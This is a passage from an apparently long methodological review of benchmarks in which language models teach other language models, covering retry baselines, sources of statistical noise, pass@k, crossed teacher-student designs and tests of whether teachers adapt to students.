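Shi and colleagues gave the student no further attempts without a teacher. Their 1,498 questions consist of 198 from GPQA Diamond, the most carefully checked part of GPQA, and 1,300 from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question. The MMLU-Pro questions cover 13 subjects, with ten questions at each of ten difficulty levels per subject. The teacher sees the student's reasoning and whether its answer was right, but not the options. The student sees the options but isn't told whether its answer was right. The two go through five rounds of dialogue even if the first answer was right, so a lesson can also lower the score.

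The student, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, scored 47.73% before any lesson. The best of the 14 teachers was another copy of the same model, with a gain of 11.01 points. Gemini 1.5 Pro followed with 7.48, Llama 3.1 405B with 6.14 and OpenAI's o1-mini with 5.84. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came ninth with 3.81, behind the small Llama 3.1 8B with 4.87, and Phi-3.5-mini was last with 1.20. All the models date from 2024, so the ranking is weak evidence about current ones.

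Shi and colleagues conclude that effective teaching strategies matter more than model size. Gemini turned 188 wrong answers into right ones, close to Llama 3.1 70B's 200, but it also turned 75 right answers into wrong ones, about twice Llama's 36.

But the winning teacher's only advantage over its student was knowing the verdict. The 11 points could come from good questions, five rounds of extra reasoning, or hints that the first answer was wrong, and the design has no condition that separates these.

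A rough calculation shows how much the verdict alone could raise a student's score. Suppose the student learned whether its answer was right, kept its right answers, and replaced each wrong one with a random choice among the other options. It would correct about a third of its 105 wrong answers on GPQA Diamond and, with ten options per question, a ninth of its 678 wrong answers on MMLU-Pro. That is about 110 questions, or 7.4 points, a larger gain than 12 of the 14 teachers achieved. No student received the verdict this plainly, and a real model might repeat its first answer, so the calculation doesn't estimate how much of the gain came from teaching. But it shows that a student could gain 5 or 10 points without learning anything about the subject.

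The differences between teachers are more informative than the gains. All the teachers had the same student, questions, number of rounds and access to verdicts. If retrying alone would have added 5 points for every teacher, subtracting those points would not change the ranking or the gaps. The gap of almost 10 points between Llama 3.1 70B and Phi-3.5-mini must therefore come from what the teachers wrote and how the student responded. Some teachers may have drawn longer replies from the student, which would give it more computation. The teachers' rankings were similar on the two sources of questions, with a correlation of 0.87.

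The ranking doesn't show which teachers were better than no teacher. If retrying alone raised scores by 5 points, nine of the fourteen teachers produced smaller gains than that. To find out, researchers could run the same five rounds with a teacher that writes only "Please think about your answer again", once without the verdict on the student's answer and once with it.

### The two-run stability check

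Shi and colleagues ran three of the teachers twice on the 448 questions of the main GPQA set to test the reliability of their results. Llama 3.1 70B gained 6.92 points both times. Llama 3.1 405B gained 5.58 and 5.80 points, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 4.69 and 4.91. One question is worth 0.22 points, so no gain differed between runs by more than one question.

This check offers limited reassurance because teacher and student both ran at temperature 0 and both runs used the same untaught answers, so the dialogues had little opportunity to differ. It shows that repeating the procedure gives the same result, but not that the order of the teachers would stay the same with a different set of questions.

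The published scores suggest that the models' order might not hold on a different set of questions. The 448 questions include the 198 of GPQA Diamond, on which Llama 3.1 70B had a net gain of 25 questions, Llama 3.1 405B of 16 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet of 11. On all 448, their net gains in the first run were 31, 25 and 21. If the shared questions came out the same way in both experiments, the net gains on the other 250 were 6, 9 and 10, and the order is reversed. Differences this small may be chance, but the two identical-looking runs could not have shown whether the order depends on the choice of questions.

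### Socratic Students: a model teaching itself

Ambati and colleagues obtained the 85-point gain in mathematics with a 72-billion-parameter teacher. The student, Qwen2.5-7B, scored 10% before the conversation, 29% after its first question, 56% after the second and 96% after the fifth. When the researchers replaced the teacher with models of 32, 14 and 7 billion parameters, the last of which was the student model itself, the student's scores rose almost identically.

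Ambati and colleagues suggest that the benefit comes more from the role-play than from the teacher's strength, and that reasoning through conversation works better than reasoning alone. The results fit the first claim, but the second is untested because the student had to answer without written working before the conversation and so never reasoned alone. Qwen2.5-7B can usually solve school mathematics problems if it writes out its steps. A retry baseline that let it do so might produce much the same gain without a conversation. In TeachBench, where the student could write out its reasoning in every condition, self-teaching added less than two points beyond the topic list.

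Question selection is a smaller problem for measuring the size of the gain. Although the student had already failed these problems, its 10% starting score shows that the researchers didn't assume a baseline of zero. Selection does make it harder to compare teachers. For each larger teacher, the researchers drew a new set of problems that the teacher could solve, but they didn't do so for self-teaching. The four curves therefore use partly different problems, and those for self-teaching may have been harder.

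The results on programming tasks are evidence against the idea that role-play is enough. The 72-billion-parameter teacher raised the student's chance of success by about 40 points and the 32-billion one by about 30, while the two smaller teachers, one of which was a copy of the student, lowered it. Ambati and colleagues think that the weaker teachers could solve the tasks but steered the student toward unproductive approaches. The form of the test may also matter, because a student that must answer with a program still writes many lines. A ban on explanations therefore probably handicaps it less than in mathematics and leaves less missing reasoning for a conversation to restore.

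The study mainly aimed to train students to ask better questions. Comparing trained with untrained students needs no retry baseline, since both had the same number of turns. The researchers sampled several possible questions at each turn, checked which one led to the best answers, and trained the student to prefer it. In mathematics, trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B reached 71–78% after one question, compared with 51% for the untrained model under the same conditions. After five questions all of them were at 96–97%, so the training reduced the number of turns needed but hardly changed the final score.

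## Sampling the student repeatedly and stating the uncertainty

Every score in these evaluations depends partly on chance. In TeachBench, Li and colleagues run three lessons on each of 166 mathematics questions and sample 64 answers after each lesson, so a teacher's score is an average of 31,872 answers. Because those answers come from only 498 lessons on the same 166 questions, the score may be too imprecise to separate teachers that differ by a point. Sampling more answers per lesson can't make up for the limited number of questions and lessons.

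### Three layers of chance

Question noise comes from the choice of test questions. A different set of 166 questions on the same syllabus would be slightly easier or harder, or would suit one teacher better. Dialogue noise comes from the lesson the teacher happens to give. One lesson on functions may explain how to find where a function is defined, while another by the same teacher may not. Answer noise comes from variation in the student's answers. After the same lesson, the student may answer the same question correctly in 40 of 64 attempts.

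With *Q* questions, *D* dialogues per question and *S* answers per dialogue, the variance of a teacher's average score is

$$\text{Var}(\text{score}) = \frac{\sigma_Q^2}{Q} + \frac{\sigma_D^2}{QD} + \frac{\sigma_A^2}{QDS}$$

Here σ_Q² is the variance of the true solve rates between questions, and σ_D² is the variance between dialogues about the same question. σ_A² is the variance of a single answer, which is *p*(1 − *p*) for a solve rate *p*, averaged over questions and dialogues. The square root of the sum is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured score and the score that unlimited questions, dialogues and answers would give.

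More answers reduce only the answer term, more dialogues reduce the dialogue and answer terms, and only more questions reduce all three. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for ordinary benchmarks, which have no dialogue term, and recommends adding answers only until the answer term is small compared with the question term. If solve rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a second answer per question cuts the variance by a third, six answers cut it by five ninths, and no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds.

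Miller advises against setting the temperature to 0 to remove answer noise, because the student then always gives its most likely answer. On a true-or-false test, it would always solve a question it otherwise solves 60% of the time, and never solve one it otherwise solves 40% of the time. If solve rates were evenly spread between 0 and 1, this would triple the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4. EducationQ and Teach2Eval both ran at temperature 0.

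Running the whole evaluation again doesn't reveal question noise either. Wang (2025) points out in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that repeated runs on the same questions show only how much the models' outputs vary. The two-run stability check in EducationQ has this limitation.

### Comparing two teachers on the same questions

When two teachers give lessons on the same questions, a hard question lowers both their scores, so most of the question noise cancels. What remains is the extent to which one teacher is better on some questions and worse on others. The variance of the difference between their scores is

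$$\text{Var}(\text{difference}) = \frac{\sigma_\Delta^2}{Q} + \frac{2\sigma_D^2}{QD} + \frac{2\sigma_A^2}{QDS}$$

where σ_Δ is the standard deviation, across questions, of the true difference between the two teachers. The last two terms are doubled because each teacher has its own dialogues and answers.

TeachBench gives no error margins in its tables and doesn't report the quantities needed to calculate them, so the following values are only illustrative. Suppose the solve rate varies between dialogues with a standard deviation of 0.10, the difference between the teachers varies across questions with the same standard deviation, and the answer variance is 0.12. The table gives the resulting variances in squared percentage points.

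| | 1 answer per dialogue | 64 answers | Unlimited answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question term | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Dialogue term | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Answer term | 4.82 | 0.08 | 0 |
| Standard error of the difference | 2.4 points | 1.04 points | 1.00 points |

Sampling 64 answers instead of one cuts the standard error by more than half, but sampling more would barely reduce it further. The 95% margin is 1.96 standard errors, or about 2 points. The best teacher scored 68.16% and the worst 66.54%, a gap of 1.62 points, so on these assumptions TeachBench can't distinguish even the best teacher from the worst.

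The answer variance of 0.12 is probably close to the truth. Wang found that on many benchmarks the Beta(*p*, 1 − *p*) distribution describes how a model's solve rates vary across questions, where *p* is its average solve rate. This implies an answer variance of half of *p*(1 − *p*), or 0.11 for an average of 67.6%. The other two values are guesses. If both were 0.05 instead of 0.10, the margin would be about 1.1 points, and a gap of 1.62 points would exceed it. Li and colleagues could use their own data to determine whether the gap exceeds the margin, since they have three dialogues for each question.

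The choice of formula matters at least as much as these values. An analyst who ignored the pairing, as if the two scores came from different tests, would get a standard error of about 3.4 points. An analyst who treated all 31,872 answers per teacher as independent would get 0.37 points, and the 1.62-point gap would look like overwhelming evidence.

TeachBench's larger effects are more certain. Suppose the effect of a lesson, compared with no instruction, varies across questions by 0.20, twice as much as the assumed difference between teachers. The standard error of the gain is then about 1.7 points, and the best teacher's gain of 7.63 points is more than four times that. So the topic list and lesson together very probably help in mathematics, although the ranking of the teachers may be mostly luck.

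### Pass@k and the student's "latent" ability

Li and colleagues also use their 64 answers to report pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct. This measure became popular through research on programming. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) tested models on 164 programming problems. One model solved 37.7% of them with a single attempt and 77.5% with at least one of 100 attempts. The second figure has some practical meaning for programming, because a programmer can often run tests and keep the program that passes, but a student sitting an exam can't try 100 answers and keep the right one.

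The simplest way to measure pass@k is to sample *k* answers once and check whether any is right, but this gives only a yes or no for each question. Chen and colleagues instead sample a larger number *n*, count the correct answers *c*, and calculate

$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}\right]$$

The fraction is the share of possible sets of *k* answers, drawn from the *n*, that contain no correct one. If 3 of 10 answers are correct and *k* is 4, 35 of the 210 possible sets contain none, so the estimate is 1 − 35/210, or 0.83. Putting the observed solve rate of 0.3 into 1 − (1 − *p*)⁴ would give only 0.76. Chen and colleagues show that this shortcut is biased, whereas the estimator above is right on average.

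Researchers often sample only *k* answers to save money, according to *Are Your LLMs Capable of Stable Reasoning?* (2024). Li and colleagues had 64 answers, so they could have used the estimator at *k* = 4 and 16 without sampling more, but they apparently didn't. Nearly all of their main results for these values of *k* are whole multiples of 1/166 or 1/498, which is what we would expect if each dialogue were scored as a single yes or no. Scoring this way makes the results much noisier than necessary. At *k* = 4, answer noise alone gives the untaught student's score a standard error of almost 2 points.

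| *k* | Random guessing | No instruction | Topic list only | Average of 11 teachers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0% | 60.5% | 64.9% | 67.6% |
| 4 | 68.4% | 87.3% | 84.7% | 86.0% |
| 16 | 99.0% | 94.6% | 94.4% | 95.0% |
| 64 | over 99.99% | 97.6% | 97.0% | 97.8% |

The teachers' average gain is 7 points at *k* = 1 but disappears at higher values of *k*. Li and colleagues conclude that teaching helps the student use its latent ability but does not raise the limit of that ability.

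Their estimate of that ability is pass@64, which random guessing inflates. The table shows that the problem begins well before *k* = 64. The questions come from C-Eval (Huang, Bai and colleagues, 2023), a Chinese collection of multiple-choice questions, each with four options and one correct answer. Someone guessing at random would get at least one right answer in four attempts 68% of the time, and in sixteen attempts 99% of the time. The student's highest score at *k* = 16, with any teacher, was 96.2%. The guesser scores higher because its choices vary, while a student with a firm misconception may choose the same wrong option all sixteen times.

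The untaught student failed all 64 attempts on only 4 of the 166 questions, so no teacher could have raised pass@64 by more than 2.4 percentage points. Li and colleagues may still be right that lessons mainly help the student use knowledge it already has, but this test could hardly have contradicted them.

The scores at higher *k* also add little to what pass@1 shows about the taught student. Given only the teachers' average of 67.6% at *k* = 1, Wang's curve predicts 86.2%, 94.5% and 97.8% for the three higher values of *k*, all within half a point of the measured averages. For the untaught student, it predicts 81% at *k* = 4, well below the measured 87%. Luck could explain part of that difference. The student's answers may also have been more varied before the lesson, which would lower its score with one attempt but help it with four.

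Other researchers have also recognised the problem with guessing. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) uses pass@k to find the limits of a model's reasoning, but warns that in mathematics a model can reach the right answer by faulty reasoning, and that this matters more as *k* grows. *INFUSER* (2026) leaves purely multiple-choice tests out of its pass@k results. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) proposes Cover@τ, the share of problems on which at least a proportion τ of the answers are correct. If τ is one half and the student answers each question 64 times, random guessing would score almost zero. Li and colleagues could calculate Cover@τ from the answers they already have, which would show how many questions a lesson taught the student to answer reliably.

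### Intervals that keep each question together

To calculate the standard error of the difference between two teachers, researchers can average the student's scores on each question under each teacher, subtract one average from the other, and divide the standard deviation of these differences by the square root of the number of questions. The differences already include dialogue and answer noise as well as variation between questions, so researchers don't need to estimate the three separately.

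The bootstrap can estimate uncertainty when there is no simple formula for it, as with the normalized gain. A program draws 166 questions at random from the original 166 with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. Each draw of a question includes all its dialogues and answers for both teachers. The program then calculates the result and repeats the procedure, say, 2,000 times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. Miller considers this unnecessary for plain averages over many questions, because the formula gives the same answer.

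Uncertainty should be estimated by resampling whole questions rather than individual answers, because a student's repeated answers to the same question are related. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses several paraphrases of each question and, for the same reason, resamples the questions, not the paraphrases. The Python library *evalci* (2026) calculates intervals for data in which every model answers the same questions several times.

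Sometimes even whole questions aren't independent. In INTERACT, nine quiz questions test the student on a single article after the same conversation. An unlucky conversation can lower the score on all nine, so researchers should resample whole articles. In Miller's analysis of DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the standard error was three times as large when the calculation allowed for questions that share a passage.

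### Fresh attempts from the same point

Most evaluations compare the student's final score with a baseline measured before the lesson. Researchers can also measure the effect of a single intervention partway through by letting the student continue from the same point with and without it. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to study a training method in which a student learns from a teacher's word-by-word preferences. In the experiment, the student was Qwen3-1.7B with its weights fixed, and the teacher was the larger Qwen3-4B.

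The researchers chose 10 mathematics problems that the teacher had solved in all four attempts and the student in none, which gave them 40 failed solutions by the student. They found 5,926 places in these solutions where the two models preferred different next tokens. At each place, they sampled up to four tokens from the teacher, substituted each one for the student's token, and let the student finish the solution four times. For comparison, they also let the student continue from the same place 16 times without help. At the 5,901 places where the teacher's token had changed something, they subtracted the student's success rate without help from its success rate with the teacher's token.

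The student succeeded in 11.31% of continuations with the teacher's token and 9.91% without it, a gain of 1.4 percentage points. All 40 original solutions had failed, so using those failures as the baseline would have credited the teacher with about 11 points. That inflated gain would come from choosing questions that the student has failed, as described earlier. Matching the starting point also matters because some solutions are much harder to rescue than others. Without a matched baseline, the success rate would reflect both that difficulty and the effect of the teacher's token.

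Li, Hou and colleagues measured differences at thousands of places in 40 solutions to 10 problems. Because places in the same solution aren't independent, they averaged the differences within each solution and tested whether the 40 averages differed from zero. The gain was 1.41 points, with a 95% interval from 0.66 to 2.15, which they checked with a bootstrap that resampled whole solutions. Averaging within each problem instead gave a gain of 1.22 points (p = 0.015, meaning that if the true effect were zero, a result at least this far from zero would occur about 1.5% of the time). Averaging by problem is safer because four solutions to the same problem probably resemble one another, but it leaves only 10 averages, from deliberately selected problems. The size of the gain may be quite different elsewhere.

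The teacher in this experiment only replaced single tokens, but the design would also suit dialogues. Researchers could stop a conversation just before one of the teacher's messages and let the student continue 16 times with the message and 16 times with only an instruction to carry on. This would measure the effect of that message at that point in the lesson. Testing every message this way would take a lot of computation, so they would probably have to test a sample of messages.

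### Comparing many teachers

A 95% margin applies to a comparison chosen before seeing the results. TeachBench has twelve teachers in mathematics, counting the student model's lessons to itself, which makes 66 possible pairs. If all twelve were equally good, about three pairs would still appear to differ at the 5% level. Comparing the best and worst teachers means picking the pair with the largest gap after seeing the results, so the 2-point margin is too small for that comparison.

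The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of comparisons. With 66 pairs and the standard error of 1.04 points from the worked example, a gap would have to be about 3.5 points to count as a real difference. On the same assumptions, twelve equally good teachers would show an average gap of about 2.4 points between the highest and lowest scores. The actual gap of 1.62 points is smaller, so it gives no reason to believe that the teachers differ, though it suggests that the assumed noise may be somewhat too high.

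Researchers can reduce the problem by deciding beforehand which comparisons matter. Comparing each of the eleven external teachers with self-teaching requires 11 tests instead of 66, and the corrected margin falls to about 3 points. That is still more than the 1.62 points by which the best external teacher beat self-teaching.

Comparing subgroups raises the same issue. Li, Hou and colleagues divided the places in the student's solutions into 23 overlapping groups, for example by position or type of word. At places where the teacher preferred a word such as "wait" or "but", the gain was 6.6 points and was significant at the 5% level when they averaged by solution (p = 0.045) but not when they averaged by problem (p = 0.116). They didn't correct for the number of comparisons, and they call these results exploratory, which seems right.

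### Spending a fixed budget

Dialogues and answers both cost money, so researchers have to decide how many of each to buy. If a dialogue costs as much as *c* answers and the number of questions is fixed, the variance is lowest when the number of answers per dialogue is

$$S = \sqrt{c \cdot \frac{\sigma_A^2}{\sigma_D^2}}$$

With the values assumed above and a dialogue that takes as much compute as 10 answers, *S* is about 11. The table compares four designs that use almost the same total compute as TeachBench's.

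| Questions | Dialogues per question | Answers per dialogue | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 166 | 3 | 64 | 1.04 points |
| 166 | 20 | 1 | 1.18 points |
| 166 | 10 | 12 | 0.92 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 26 | 0.63 points |

Sampling fewer answers in order to run more dialogues helps a little, but adding questions helps much more. The table leaves out the effort of writing or finding good new questions. C-Eval has only 189 high-school mathematics questions, so a larger test would need questions from other collections.

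Miller also gives a formula for the number of questions needed to detect a given difference. With TeachBench's three dialogues and 64 answers, it would take about 540 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 1.62 points. Miller's example has 198 questions, as many as the GPQA Diamond part of EducationQ. On Miller's assumptions, a test of that size can reliably detect only differences of at least 13.2 points between two models with one answer per question, or 7.5 points with ten. EducationQ tested each student once per question, so small differences between teachers on that set are weak evidence that one teaches better.

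Published advice on repeating answers may seem contradictory. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) found that, for a fixed budget on MMLU, asking each question three times gave an error 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as adding first more questions and then different wordings of the prompt. Wang, however, found that averaging repeated answers can greatly improve comparisons between models. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems (Chen et al.), averaging reduced the smallest detectable difference from 8 points to between 2 and 4.

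Messing estimated accuracy on MMLU as a whole, where differences in difficulty between questions cause most of the error. Wang compared pairs of models on the same questions, where difficulty largely cancels and answer noise is often the larger part of the remaining error. Comparing teachers is closer to Wang's case, so repeated answers are worth collecting at first, but dialogue noise, which ordinary benchmarks don't have, limits how much they help.

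To find that limit, researchers can run a small pilot, as Messing recommends. It needs at least two dialogues per question and several answers after each dialogue. The variation among answers after the same dialogue gives the answer variance. Solve rates also vary between dialogues on the same question, and the dialogue variance is the part of that variation that answer noise can't explain. With only one dialogue per question, as in the last design in the table, researchers could still calculate a valid error margin, but they couldn't separate dialogue noise from real differences between questions.

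Evaluators could also give the student more attempts at the questions where its results vary most. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (Saha, Wagde and Kveton, 2026) does this with a model that grades answers, sampling it most often where its scores vary most. Under the same approach, a question the student solves half the time would get about 3.6 times as many attempts as one it solves 98% of the time. Each question must still have the same weight in the final average, or the score would be skewed towards the questions with more attempts.

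## Dividing the gain between teacher and student

A student's gain depends on both the teacher and the student. If a student improves by 10 points, the teacher may have explained well, the student may be good at using help, or the two may suit each other. An evaluation with only one student can't separate these causes.

A crossed design pairs every teacher with every student on the same questions. Researchers can then split the gain of each pair into four parts:

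$$\text{gain}_{ts} = \mu + \alpha_t + \beta_s + \gamma_{ts}$$

Here μ is the average gain over all pairs. The teacher effect α_t is the average gain of all students taught by teacher *t*, minus μ. The student effect β_s is student *s*'s average gain over all teachers, minus μ. The interaction γ_ts is the remainder, and it is positive if this teacher and this student do better together than their averages predict. Without interaction, the teachers rank in the same order for every student, so one student is enough to find that order. If researchers measure each pair only once, the remainder also includes random variation, and they need repeated runs to separate it from the interaction.

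### A grid of three teachers and three students

Shi and colleagues crossed three models on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond. The table gives the gains in percentage points.

| Student | Taught by Llama 3.1 70B | Taught by Qwen 2.5 72B | Taught by Mistral Nemo | Student's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 12.63 | 8.08 | 4.55 | 8.42 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 8.59 | 4.55 | 2.53 | 5.22 |
| Mistral Nemo | 7.07 | 2.53 | 0.00 | 3.20 |
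| Teacher's average | 9.43 | 5.05 | 2.36 | 5.61 |

Llama's teacher effect is 9.43 − 5.61, or +3.82, and Qwen's student effect is 5.22 − 5.61, or −0.39. Without an interaction, Qwen should gain 5.61 + 3.82 − 0.39 = 9.04 points from Llama's lessons. It gained 8.59, so the remainder is 0.45 points, less than one question is worth. The largest of the nine remainders is 0.62 points.

One can compare the parts by squaring each effect and adding the squares over all nine pairs. Teacher effects then account for 64% of the variation in gains, student effects for 35%, and the remainder for 1%.

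The teachers rank in the same order for all three students, and Shi and colleagues conclude that the choice of student hardly affects their rankings. The grid supports this for three teachers whose scores are far apart, but teachers with similar scores could easily change places with a different student. The grid also makes it less likely that Llama 3.1 70B came first in the main ranking of 14 teachers just because it was teaching a copy of itself. Llama was the best teacher for Qwen and Mistral too, and models that taught themselves did only 0.1 points better on average than the separate effects of teacher and student predict.

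The fit is suspiciously good, though. Each gain is the number of answers that improved minus the number that got worse. When Llama taught Mistral, about 24 wrong answers became right and 10 right answers became wrong. Luck would normally change a difference like that by several questions, yet no remainder is much larger than one question. The close fit is probably partly a coincidence, and the remainders would very likely be larger on another 198 questions.

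### Thirteen teachers and thirteen students

Cupiał and colleagues built much larger grids, with 169 teacher-student pairs on each of four task sets, and found the opposite balance. Their fixed-effect analysis calculates what share of the variation in gains is accounted for by each student's average gain, then does the same for teachers. The last column of the table below gives the average difference between a student's final accuracy with its best teacher and with its worst.

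| Task set | Student effects | Teacher effects | Remainder | Best minus worst teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH | 85.8% | 9.3% | 4.9% | 15.8 points |
| Codeforces | 82.7% | 9.7% | 7.6% | 16.3 points |
| BBEH Linguini | 79.9% | 13.2% | 6.9% | 11.7 points |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 96.3% | 1.2% | 2.5% | 9.0 points |

These percentages exaggerate the imbalance because they come from squared effects. On Omni-MATH, the student share is about nine times the teacher share, but the student effects are only about three times as spread out as the teacher effects (√(85.8/9.3)).

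Cupiał and colleagues measured gains relative to the first attempt, so the student effect includes whatever a student gains by retrying without a teacher. It is therefore broader than the ability to use feedback, which is how they interpret it. On Omni-MATH, the gain from retrying alone ranged from 7.4 points for Llama 3.2 1B to 49.6 for Qwen3.5-27B. Students that gained more by retrying alone also tended to gain more with their best teacher (correlation of 0.75 across the thirteen students).

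Subtracting the retry baseline reverses which student seems to make better use of feedback. With its best teacher, Qwen3.5-27B gained 59.0 points and Llama 3.1 8B gained 40.8. But Qwen finished only 10.8 points higher than it did by retrying, while Llama finished 27.2 points higher. The grids show that the total gain depends heavily on the student, but much of the student's effect has nothing to do with being taught.

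The same problem affects the comparison between first-attempt accuracy and use of feedback. On Codeforces, GPT-OSS-120B solved 68.3% of the problems on its first attempt and Gemma 4 31B solved 57.5%. After up to ten attempts with feedback, averaged over all teachers, Gemma had solved 91.1% and GPT-OSS about 81%. Gemma's normalized gain was 0.79, compared with 0.41 for GPT-OSS. Cupiał and colleagues conclude that solving a problem on the first attempt and improving from feedback are different abilities.

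With teachers, Gemma gained about 21 points more than GPT-OSS on Codeforces, but it also gained 18 points more when both models just retried. The difference there is mostly in how well the models recover from a failed attempt, with or without help. The linguistics puzzles are better evidence that the models differ in how well they use feedback, because Gemma's gain was about 16 points larger with teachers and only 7 points larger without them.

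### Why the choice of models matters

The two studies seem to disagree about whether the teacher or the student matters more, but both answers depend on which models the researchers included. Suppose three teachers have effects of −3, 0 and +3 points, and three students have effects of −9, 0 and +9. The students then account for 90% of the variation (81 / (81 + 9)). If the researchers instead use students with effects of −1, 0 and +1, the students account for 10%, even though the teachers are the same.

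Shi and colleagues' three students were all large enough to follow a lesson and scored between 35% and 47% without teaching. Cupiał and colleagues included students with as few as one billion parameters. On ARC-AGI-1, Llama 3.2 1B gained 0.8 points with its best teacher, while Qwen3.5-27B gained 63.3. Students this weak score about the same with every teacher, so including them raises the student share and lowers the teacher share. That is probably why the teacher share is smallest on ARC-AGI-1.

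The choice of teacher can still matter when the student effect is large. Someone choosing a teacher for a particular student gets the same student effect with any teacher, so the relevant figure is the gap between the best and worst teachers, which is 9 to 16 points in the last column of the table. Some of that gap is luck. With the same run-to-run variation of 2 points as in the earlier example, thirteen equally good teachers would still show a gap of almost 7 points. That could explain most of the gap on ARC-AGI-1, but not the gaps on Omni-MATH and Codeforces.

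The remainders in the larger grids are small, but they may include some real interaction between teacher and student. On Codeforces, Gemma 4 26B was the best teacher for eight of the nine stronger students but for none of the four weakest, which did best with GPT-OSS or Qwen3.5-4B. This could mean that weak students need a different kind of feedback. However, the pattern was found by looking through the results afterwards, and the best teachers may have had similar results.

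Interactions between teacher and student may matter more when the student learns by changing its weights. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) trained a range of students on solutions written by different teachers. Solutions from the strong DeepSeek-R1 often helped the small Qwen-2.5-3B little, while those from Qwen-3-4B-Thinking could be ineffective for the larger Qwen-3-14B. There was no simple rule for matching teachers to students by size or model family. A student that only reads a lesson in context doesn't have to learn to write like its teacher, which may be why a good teacher is more often good for all students in that setting.

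### Does solving ability predict teaching ability?

A crossed design can also test whether the best solvers are the best teachers, because every model plays both roles. Cupiał and colleagues ranked the teachers by how many problems they had solved at their first attempt as students. For each student, they compared this ranking with a ranking of the teachers by the student's average accuracy over all ten attempts. The average rank correlation was 0.21 on Omni-MATH, 0.33 on ARC-AGI-1, 0.44 on the linguistics puzzles and 0.53 on Codeforces. In 30–41% of the teacher pairs they compared, the teacher that had solved fewer problems got better results, compared with the roughly 50% expected if solving ability were irrelevant.

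However, first-attempt accuracy is a poor measure of some of these models' ability. Gemma 4 26B, the best teacher for most students on Omni-MATH, solved about 24% of the problems on its first attempt, compared with 55% for GPT-OSS-120B. But when each model used its own feedback, Gemma reached 67% and GPT-OSS reached 62%. If Gemma's first attempts failed mainly because of formatting, it was not worse at math than GPT-OSS. A better measure of solving ability would probably correlate more closely with teaching ability.

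In EducationQ, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B had nearly the same untaught scores on GPQA Diamond (46.97% and 45.45%), but Llama's students gained almost twice as much on average. The difference was similar on the full set of questions, where Llama's students gained 11.01 points and Qwen's gained 5.41. Solving ability helps a teacher, but two models that solve problems equally well can still differ in how well they teach.

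### Testing whether a teacher adapts

An interaction can arise even if the teacher doesn't adapt to its students, because a teacher that always gives short hints may suit some students better than others. A teacher adapts when it changes its instruction because of something it has learned about the student, so the natural test is to change that information and see whether the teaching changes.

In the survey by Adak and colleagues, 20 of 88 studies estimated what the learner knew, and 14 of those used the estimate to choose what the tutor did next. Only nine also had an explicit teaching policy and measured a result.

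Borchers and Shou (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Match Tutoring System Adaptivity?*, tested adaptation by removing information from the tutor's prompt. They took 75 moments from sessions in which children solved equations with a parent's help, and asked three models for advice. Each model received the full description of the moment and five versions, each missing one item: the child's correct steps, the child's errors, the suggested next step, the skills involved, or the hints already shown. A program converted the answers to lists of numbers that represent their meaning and measured how far apart they were. Llama 3 70B's advice changed significantly when the errors were missing (p = 0.035). The other 14 comparisons showed no significant change.

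With 15 comparisons, one result like that is quite likely by chance. But the test was also too strict to show that the models ignored the information. To estimate how much answers differ by chance, Borchers and Shou shuffled all the answers and paired them at random, so most pairs came from different moments. To count as having an effect, a missing item therefore had to change an answer about as much as switching to a different child and equation would. A better baseline would be the difference between two answers from the same model to the same question. The models also date from 2024.

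Harootonian, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?*, used a simpler task in which they could calculate the best lesson. A learner moves down a network of points, collecting the reward at each one, but knows only some of the connections. The teacher sees the whole network and one path the learner took, and may reveal one connection. An ideal teacher works out what the learner probably doesn't know, since a learner doing its best would have taken a better path if it had known one. The value of revealing connection *x* is then

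$$U(x) = \sum_{K} P(K \mid \text{path})\,\big[V(K \cup \{x\}) - V(K)\big]$$

where *K* is a possible set of connections the learner knows and *V* is the most reward it can collect with that knowledge. A lazier teacher could just reveal the connection with the largest rewards at its ends, even if the learner had obviously used it already.

The ideal teacher fitted most models' choices better than any such shortcut did. This is good evidence that these models can use a learner's behaviour to decide what to teach, at least when the instructions explain how the learner behaves. Before the models chose a connection to teach, Harootonian and colleagues also asked them to name three that the learner probably didn't know. This exercise had helped people, but although the models did it sensibly, their later teaching didn't reliably improve, and in some cases it got worse.

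### Sherpa: students with different preferences

Xu and colleagues went further and trained a teacher to adapt to its students. They first needed students that required different teaching from one another, which they did not find among ordinary models. When a teacher used six fixed strategies with Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.1 8B, some students improved more than others, but the pattern across strategies was similar for all three. In the additive model, this is a student effect with little interaction.

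Telling the students to have preferences didn't work either. They were supposed to reply only with a complaint when the teacher used the wrong strategy. They complained in 65% of their replies but stopped there in only 29%. In the other replies with a complaint, they went on solving the problem.

So Xu and colleagues built the interaction in. Their student, Qwen3-1.7B with its weights fixed, solves 36% of the 528 test problems unaided. Between it and the teacher they put two gates, each run by another language model. The first is the filter for final answers described earlier. The second blocks any message that doesn't match the student's preference, of which there are six:

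- feedback on the student's latest attempt
- the reason why a step holds
- the current subgoal and how it helps
- one new step, worked and explained
- an independent check of an earlier result
- a comparison of two possible approaches

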